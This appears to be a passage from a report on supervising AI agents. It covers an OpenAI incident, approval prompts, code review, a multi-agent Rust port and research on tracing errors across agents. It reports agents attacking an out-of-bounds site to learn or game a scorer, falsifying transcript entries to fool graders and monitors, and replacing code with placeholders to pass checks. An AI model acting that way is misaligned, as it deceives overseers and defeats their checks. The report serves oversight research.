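The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find or steal solutions to the tasks. METR argues that most agents mainly wanted to know how the automated scorer worked. Its analysis agents labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The analysis agents judged the scorer to be the main motive in about 60% of cases and solutions or records in about 30%.

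The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. METR's interpretation is more likely given these figures, but OpenAI's could still be right for a large minority of the agents. Many agents had no clear plan and were just looking for something useful.

### Records that agents had falsified

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. These entries show a command that never ran, or a result that the command did not produce. The agents wanted to convince the scorer that they had solved their tasks in the approved way. All the cases METR found were small experiments and obvious once someone looked at them. METR found no case in which an agent had successfully changed an entry after the system had stored it.

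OpenAI also reports that its models tried to tamper with records, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to contradict METR's statement, though the two may be about different things. METR's statement covers the transcripts OpenAI gave it, for the period up to 13 July. OpenAI's covers the attempts it noticed and the logs that its automated graders and monitors use. OpenAI does not say whether those logs are the same records as METR's transcripts.

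If they are separate, both statements can be true, but then OpenAI gave outside investigators less reliable records than its own monitors use. If they are the same, OpenAI may mean only that no agent altered the log itself. An unaltered log can still contain a false result that misleads a monitor. METR's report slightly supports the second possibility, because METR guesses that a scoring model would have read the same kind of transcript METR had. But checking OpenAI's claims was outside the agreed scope.

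The difference matters for OpenAI's plan to catch future incidents with a monitor that reads agents' reasoning and tool calls. In July, such a monitor would have had access to the agents' undisguised reasoning and, earlier in the transcript, the steps they took to prepare a falsification. A monitor that saw only a short stretch of tool calls might have accepted the false entries as real. A separate log of what each computer actually did, kept where agents can't reach it, would make such entries easier to find.

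The extent of the tampering is uncertain. A well-made falsification would be harder to detect than a crude test, though METR thinks it would have found some cases in between if agents had gone much further. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages but can't rule it out.

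### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These dealt with what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. OpenAI asked to add one question, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

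OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, which paraphrases some of the others. After receiving OpenAI's comments, the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Readers can't verify this without the private version.

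Critics say that a report whose subject can edit it isn't independent in the usual sense. They point out that OpenAI decides whether METR gets access after the next incident, which gives METR a reason to be gentle. They also object to the small team, the narrow dates and the use of OpenAI's own model for the analysis. Some want neutral investigators to have the kind of access official investigators get after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

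METR concedes part of this in a footnote, writing that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and knew a report could discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says these considerations influenced its decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. It also praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data on request. The growth from 285 to about 1,300 transcripts supports that praise, but it also shows how much the result depended on OpenAI's willingness, since the agreement originally provided for two days and OpenAI could have declined to provide more.

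METR's access terms were still better than in some of its earlier work. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b for dangerous capabilities, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post about the review for OpenAI's approval. In 2026, METR was at least assured that it could publish the general terms of its access, which the critics now cite.

METR had asked for much more. On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, it published a proposal for investigating the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access that outside researchers would need, and the table compares this with the access they got.

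| Access METR called for | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

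METR also suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The narrower investigation done at OpenAI produced a detailed account of five days in July, but the public still depends on OpenAI's own review for how the agents acquired their habits in training.

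## Coding agents: approval prompts and code review

Programmers have more practice than most people at supervising several AI agents at once. They rely on approving an agent's actions before it takes them and reviewing the finished code before adding it to the product. Unlike OpenAI's staff in July, a programmer usually knows what the agents are supposed to be doing and is at the keyboard when they ask for permission.

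### What a prompt asks of the person

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the agent proposes an action, such as running a command or changing a file. The software around the model then pauses the loop and shows the user the action. The user can allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

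Answering well can take a lot of knowledge. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them. A person who meets that command in a prompt has to work out:

- what the command does, including any script it starts
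- whether the branches are the user's own copies or ones that colleagues share
- whether anybody could restore them afterwards
- whether the request to clean up was meant to cover them

At best, the text of the command settles only the first point. The rest depends on what the user knows about the project and the team. Someone running four agents has to recall this knowledge for whichever agent needs approval, and may be in the middle of reading another agent's work.

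### Nearly every answer is yes

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show this, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed commands were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent submits for approval. That suggests they read plans more closely, though they may reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

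An experiment with a known right answer is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

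Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but so could a difference between testers, if those who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it accounted for that. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be with an employer's database. But even if real users rejected three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve about six in ten.

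### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Many users have largely stopped answering prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts.

Users approve agents' actions automatically more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

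Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, which is a reasonable way to supervise a long task.

The same figures are also compatible with neglect, because an agent that doesn't have to wait for approval may do more in each turn. Suppose a new user's agent takes 5 actions per turn and an experienced user's takes 20. A new user who interrupts 5% of turns then interrupts once per 100 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns interrupts less than once per 200.

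Some of the shift may have other causes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may have wanted the agent to have more independence from the start and only later changed the setting. Those who reach 750 sessions are also people who liked the product enough to keep using it.

To tell watching from neglect, researchers would need to know what the agent was doing when the user did or didn't interrupt. Useful data would include:

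- the share of harmful actions that users stop, and how often they stop them before the damage is done
- interruptions per action or per hour, as well as per turn
- whether the session was open on the user's screen
- whether the user interrupted to correct a mistake or to add a request
- changes in the same people's behaviour over time

Anthropic could get the first item by planting errors, like the one in the tester experiment, in sessions where users had switched the prompts off. That experiment covered only people who were still answering the prompts.

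### An automatic check in place of the prompt

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model handles most approvals instead of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the second model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the user starts receiving approval prompts again.

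The automatic check blocked 937 of the testers' 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that it let through, so requiring human approval as well as the automatic check for every command would have raised the total to just 943, or 89.6%.

That comparison used commands Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, and actual mistakes can be subtler. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. An attentive user would know what they had meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

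Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Consent is harder to judge when there are sub-agents. In a sub-agent's transcript, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's request would normally be, so a task the orchestrator made up looks like something the user ordered. Anthropic therefore runs the check when an agent hands over a task, while the check can still compare the task with the original request. It runs the check again on the sub-agent's actions when the results come back, but can then only attach a warning. A person answering a sub-agent's approval prompt would have the same problem, because a command can fit the assigned task even if the task itself is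 wrong.

### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that tedious prompts are only part of the problem. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because relying on agents erodes the skills a person needs to supervise them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

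In software, the authors argue, a programmer who delegates coding works through fewer hard problems and gradually loses touch with how the product works. Reviewing gets harder, so the programmer looks for shortcuts and approves faster. If the agent's developer then treats those approvals as a sign of quality and trains on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that get approved. The authors present this last step as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

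The evidence is strongest for older automation. Decades of research describe operators who lose track of a process once they only watch it, and then struggle to retake control. Studies of chatbots have found that people mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy. Early work also found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. However, watching a machine and writing an essay are both different jobs from programming with several agents.

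There is less evidence on AI agents themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also quote developers who complain that approving an agent's work is stultifying. This is evidence of shortcuts and boredom, but it doesn't show that people become worse at finding faults after years of supervising agents. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show this either, because a tester who gets careless after 50 prompts might recover after a break, whereas a break wouldn't restore a lost skill.

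Their remedies address both problems:

- **Deliberate pauses.** Reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. At important moments, the software asks which assumption an approval rests on.
- **Rest and rotation.** Employers enforce breaks, share long tasks between people, and move staff between work with and without AI.
- **Practice.** People regularly do the underlying task unaided, so that they can still judge the result.
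- **Tests of the overseer.** Employers plant known errors and track review times and refusals. A missed error can lead to a break or retraining.

The authors acknowledge that the last of these is workplace surveillance, and that staff may change how they work to score well on it. They would keep human approval for decisions that need judgement and let machines check the rest, which auto mode partly does. They don't recommend adding more prompts. They also want work to be approved by someone who doesn't benefit from it, which is awkward in coding because the person answering the prompt is usually waiting for the result. Most of these ideas come from other fields, and the paper doesn't test how well they work on people who supervise agents. Pauses and unaided practice also take some of the time that agents are meant to save.

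The authors answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This explains why adapting is harder, but not why it would fail. The experienced users who interrupt more often may already be adapting.

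Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The authors partly agree, but explanations can be wrong, and a tired person may not read them properly. The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably want what people want. The authors reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human approval can pass on the mistakes of inattentive reviewers. OpenAI's July incident supports the first point, since many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds and carried on.

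### Twice the code, thinner review

Approval prompts cover single actions. Programmers judge the quality of the resulting code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

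AI didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. Developers started using it at different times, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output with the change for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46. The company didn't assign AI to developers at random, so this estimate is uncertain too.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the company moved much of the work to AI reviewers.

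| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals doubled. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but they leave no sign of it.

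Reviewers didn't give AI-written code less attention than other code. He et al. found that, after the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports that four out of five coding agents received more comments on their work than people did, although the agents' work was merged faster.

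The decline in human review seems to affect all code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds fewer human comments per thousand lines for every type of pull request. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor. Who submits the code may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote it. Review rates are lowest for "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents at once. People reviewed about half of these operators' pull requests in early 2024, but later reviewed fewer than 30%. The later figure is about 40% if the analysis follows the same active repositories throughout.

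### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company studied by He and colleagues, reverts, which cancel an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. If thinner review were letting many more faults through, that share might have risen, so the researchers reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The lower share doesn't show that the lost human review was unnecessary.

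A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change. A security weakness can go unnoticed for years, especially if fewer people read the code. Teams may also fix a fault with new code instead of reverting. At the usage levels of April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. AI use was also associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer, but reverts fell as a share of pull requests because pull requests grew faster.

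A flat rate has at least three possible explanations. The AI reviewers may catch what people used to catch, the missing human reviews may never have caught much, or the additional faults may still be undiscovered. The company could find out which is right by planting harmless faults, or by giving a random sample of changes a thorough human review and counting the faults found.

The merge rate shows even less, because it records whether a change passed review, not whether the review was strict enough. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. Neither rate measures how well code review serves its other purpose, which is to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. A change can work perfectly even if only the agent's user has seen it, and the team may not notice this until something breaks while that person is away.

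### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used up to 64 agents at a time to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, so his account also advertises his employer's product. Willison (2026) independently checked one part of this account and found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program on his computer. This confirms that Anthropic ships the Rust version, but not that the code is good.

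The original had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days to translate it into Rust. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines.

1. 535,496 ÷ 11 = about 48,700 lines of the original translated per day.
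2. 1,009,272 ÷ 11 = about 91,800 lines added per day.
3. Reading those in ten hours a day would mean 9,180 lines an hour, or 153 a minute.

Data from the company that He and colleagues studied give a rough comparison with ordinary review. Its developers averaged 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, and the median pull request changed 61 lines. If one person read each pull request and the developers shared the reading equally, each would review about 2,700 lines a month. The company's reviewers were already falling short of that. At that rate, one developer would need 34 months to review the lines added in one day of the Bun port. The median doesn't reflect the size of a few very large changes, but even if the monthly figure were five times higher, the review would take almost seven months.

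Sumner read a lot of the new code side by side with the old, but he couldn't have read all of it carefully. He relied on several other checks instead.

| Check | What it found | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, which turns code into a runnable program | About 16,000 errors, including code that broke Rust's rules | Valid code that does the wrong thing; some memory errors in the 4% of code marked "unsafe" |
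| AI reviewers, which saw only the proposed change and were told to assume it was wrong | Faults in code that compiled, such as memory the program freed too early | Faults that the writer and reviewers, all Claude, were equally likely to overlook |
| Bun's existing tests | Failures in 972 test files, down to 23 within two days | Behaviour that nobody had thought to test |
| Random inputs, run continuously after the merge | Faults that led to about 15 pull requests | Anything outside the parsers, the parts that interpret text |

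The tests were the most important substitute for reading the code. They contained more than a million individual checks. Because they were written before the port, the agents couldn't make the work look finished by writing easy tests of their own. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, and could run unchanged against both versions. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that they were running. He merged the code only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

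He spent much of his time supervising the process. Early on, agents working in the same folder ran commands that disrupted one another's unfinished work, so he stopped the workflow and banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

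These corrections came in time because none of the code was in use yet. They also depended on the kind of knowledge that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi fear people will lose. Sumner had spent a year writing the first version of Bun himself, without AI. Someone who knew the program only through agents' summaries might not have found those comments suspicious.

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside one kind of internal check, while Rust's equivalent leaves that code out of the version released to users. One such check contained a step needed to update a web page during development, so the feature worked in the developers' version but broke for some users.

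Another fault was easier to see, because a person searching for unfinished work could have found the comment that marked it. An agent had set a limit to 64 and written in the comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase. The placeholder got through the reviews and tests, and reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

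The tests also had gaps before the port. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the same tests had not prevented. Passing the tests showed that the new Bun behaved like the old one in the cases they covered. A team building something new has no old version to compare with, and agents that write both the code and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both.

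## Tracing an error through several agents

Agents can spread a misunderstanding when they pass work along, and can share one even when they review one another's work. In 2025, four agents in the AI Village spent four days looking for a contact list that had never existed. The AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue a common goal for about two hours a day and talk in a group chat. The four agents' goal was to write a story, called *Resonance*, and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

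AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers' own account, describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet responded by creating an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro soon joined the search. Several people repeatedly told the agents that the file had never existed, but the agents kept looking. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet's version added three venues. At two hours a day, the search took up to 32 hours of agents' working time.

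### Where the claim began to look like a fact

When o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, it treated the list as real, but the only evidence was one agent's word. Sonnet could have asked where the list was. Sonnet's empty file made the claim more believable, because "Export" suggests that somebody had copied data from another system, and the 93 matched o3's number. An agent that opened the file could reasonably conclude that its contents had gone missing. The claim therefore probably began to look like a fact when Sonnet shared the file with the group. This is an inference from the order of events, since AI Digest's account doesn't include the agents' reasoning.

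The agents' memories then made the claim harder to remove. AI Digest says the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and record them as facts. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the same weakness in the Village more generally. Within a session, an agent can check a claim against its log of actions, but after enough summaries, only the conclusion is left for the next agent.

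A record of origin, also called provenance, is a note attached to each claim or file of who produced it, when and from what. For the mailing list it might have looked like this:

| Item | Produced by | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| "We have a list of 93 people" | o3, in the chat | Nothing |
| The file ending in "Export-93" | Sonnet, at o3's request | o3's message; no rows when Sonnet created it |
| The rebuilt list | Opus | Its own mailbox |

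The middle row would have exposed the mistake, because a file that was empty from the start can't have lost its contents.

The people watching knew without such a record that the list was invented. They could see the search going on and had four days to act, but they had almost no control over the agents. According to the project's blog, AI Village, any viewer could post in the group chat between April and August 2025, and some trolled the agents. So a true correction arrived through the same channel as suggestions to look at cat pictures. AI Digest could get into the agents' computers, but it avoids intervening because it wants to see what the agents do by themselves. Deleting the file and correcting the agents' memories might have ended the search much sooner.

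### Ten handoffs at 98%

A cascading error is one that spreads or grows because later agents build on it. Even a low error rate per handoff becomes a problem in a long chain. If each handoff succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n handoffs all succeed with probability pⁿ.

- Ten handoffs at 98% each: 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817, or about 82%.
- Fifty handoffs at 98% each: 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364, or about 36%.
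- To reach 98% over ten handoffs, each one would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

Real handoffs are rarely independent, and later agents sometimes repair a mistake. If they fixed half of the errors at each handoff, ten handoffs would succeed about 90% of the time. Failures may also cluster in the same difficult tasks. In the extreme case, the same 2% of tasks would cause every failure, and the whole chain would succeed 98% of the time. But later agents would then be less likely to repair mistakes, because they would tend to fail on the same tasks as earlier agents.

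The formula also treats every failure as the same size. Reid and colleagues point out that early errors in long-horizon planning compound over every later step. In the Village, one invented number led to an empty file, a four-day search and several useless mailing lists.

### Why a second agent's agreement is weak evidence

A common safeguard is to ask another agent whether the first one is right. This works well only if the two tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced 33%. In a set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models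 from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

The 60% figure doesn't show how often two models are both wrong, which also affects how much to trust their agreement. Suppose two agents each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has three wrong options.

| Assumption | Both right | Same wrong answer | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
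|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random wrong answers | 64% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Independent errors, same wrong answer 60% of the time | 64% | 2.4% | 4% |
| Both wrong on 12% of questions, same wrong answer 60% of the time | 72% | 7.2% | 9% |

In the last row, agreement still helps, because a single agent would be wrong 20% of the time. But a supervisor who assumed independent errors would expect 2% of the agreed answers to be wrong, and the real figure is more than four times that. The table also assumes that neither agent has seen the other's answer. In the Village, the agents read one another's messages all day, so four agents believing in the list was hardly better evidence than one.

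Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer. These are multiple-choice tests, where many models can pick the same plausible wrong option. Agents writing free text can be wrong in more ways, so they may make identical mistakes less often.

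Reviewer agents can also miss errors that they would make themselves. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the weaker models scored too high because they were given credit for mistakes they shared with the marker. Discussion between agents can make their answers worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, the later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

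### What goes wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups. They developed this taxonomy by analysing 150 transcripts, then used a language model to label 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task specification, repeats steps or loses the conversation history |
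| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent doesn't ask for clarification, withholds information or ignores another agent's input |
| Verification | 23.5% | Nobody checks the result, or the check is incomplete |

The mailing list failure would fall into at least two groups, since Sonnet didn't ask for clarification and nobody verified o3's claim. The shares describe the transcripts in this collection, so they don't predict what will go wrong in another company's system. They do suggest that a better model is not the only remedy, and in one case a change to a system's workflow raised its success by 9.4%. But an engineer can know the type of failure without knowing where in a particular run it happened.

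### Finding the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether AI could find that place. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. A mistake is decisive if the failed run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusting to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. By that rule, the decisive step in the hunt for the mailing list is o3's first mention of it, even though a question from Sonnet would also have prevented the search.

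The labelling took the experts about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The researchers then had language models look for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step worked best for finding the decisive step, but it was barely more accurate than random choice (14.2% versus about 11.6%). In the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), the models almost never found the mistake with any of the three methods.

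Later methods do much better, at least on short logs. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) compares results on the two parts of the benchmark. One part has 126 runs of at most ten steps, by teams of agents that an algorithm had assembled. The other has 58 mostly longer runs by Magentic-One, a system designed by people. The table gives the best score for each measure, so the figures in a row can come from different methods. All the scores are from tests in which the AI searching for the error didn't know the right answer to the original task.

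| | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Best result by August 2026 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 72.4% | 29.3% |

Bakish and colleagues have the best result so far for tracing errors in short runs. In their method, one AI agent turns the log into a graph in which each node covers a piece of work and each link shows what a later piece took from an earlier one. A second agent starts at a suspicious node and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if it can confirm in the original log that the error was already there.

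With the recent model Claude Opus 5, the graph raised step accuracy on short runs from 46.4% to 55.2%. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised accuracy from 19.8% to 53.2%, so a well-organised record can make up for much of the difference between models. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their answers were within three steps of the right one. This is a loose standard, because a seven-step window covers most of a run that has at most ten steps.

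The results for Magentic-One are a better guide to large systems. A step accuracy of 29.3% means that the method found the right step in 17 of 58 runs, so an engineer who trusted it would start in the wrong place about seven times in ten. A 2025 method called A2P had already reached the same figure with GPT-4o, an older model. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports the best agent accuracy, 72.4%, for its method, CHIEF. After OpenAI's July incident, investigators had to work through transcripts of millions of tokens each, far longer than even the Magentic-One logs.

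Attribution methods can still be useful even if they are often wrong about single runs. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall. That is enough to decide which agent to improve, but not to explain a particular customer's loss.

### Three obstacles to finding the cause

The record is sometimes incomplete. The Who&When logs, for example, contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the missing information makes it impossible to reliably identify the source of the failure in at least 21% of Who&When cases. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with full inputs, tool logs and descriptions of the systems. AI given the correct answer to each task identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases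 and the decisive step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and descriptions, the same method's accuracy was about 54% for components and 17% for steps. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

Those figures also show that most of the work of tracing an error remains even with a full record, because a mistake can look like ordinary work. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a question about which American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. Anyone who traced the answer back to its source would find the program's correct output.

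BLADE checks whether an agent used its source faithfully and within the requirements of the task. Adding these checks improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on each of four sets of runs, while a map of which steps relied on which others gave mixed results by itself. On three of the sets, checking only the 13 to 23% of handoffs that seemed most relevant worked at least as well as checking all of them, which matters to a human reviewer with limited time.

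Finally, a failure may have no single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing a program. The paper concludes that benchmarks with a single right answer make models look worse than they are. That is partly convincing, but accepting several answers also makes it easier for a model to match one by luck.

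Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. For only 66 (11.1%), replay confirmed that a particular step had made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. Each agent worked alone, so the share may differ for groups. The storm claims described earlier are a multi-agent example of a failure with no single decisive step, because correcting any one claim would have left the others in place.

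Benchmarks can hide this obstacle. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67 to 96% of the time on their data because of how the labels were assigned. A high score means little unless it beats that rule's score. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), avoids uncertain labels by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes, but each has a decisive step by design, so a tool could do very well on this benchmark and still be of little help with the storm claims.

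### Who answers for the agent

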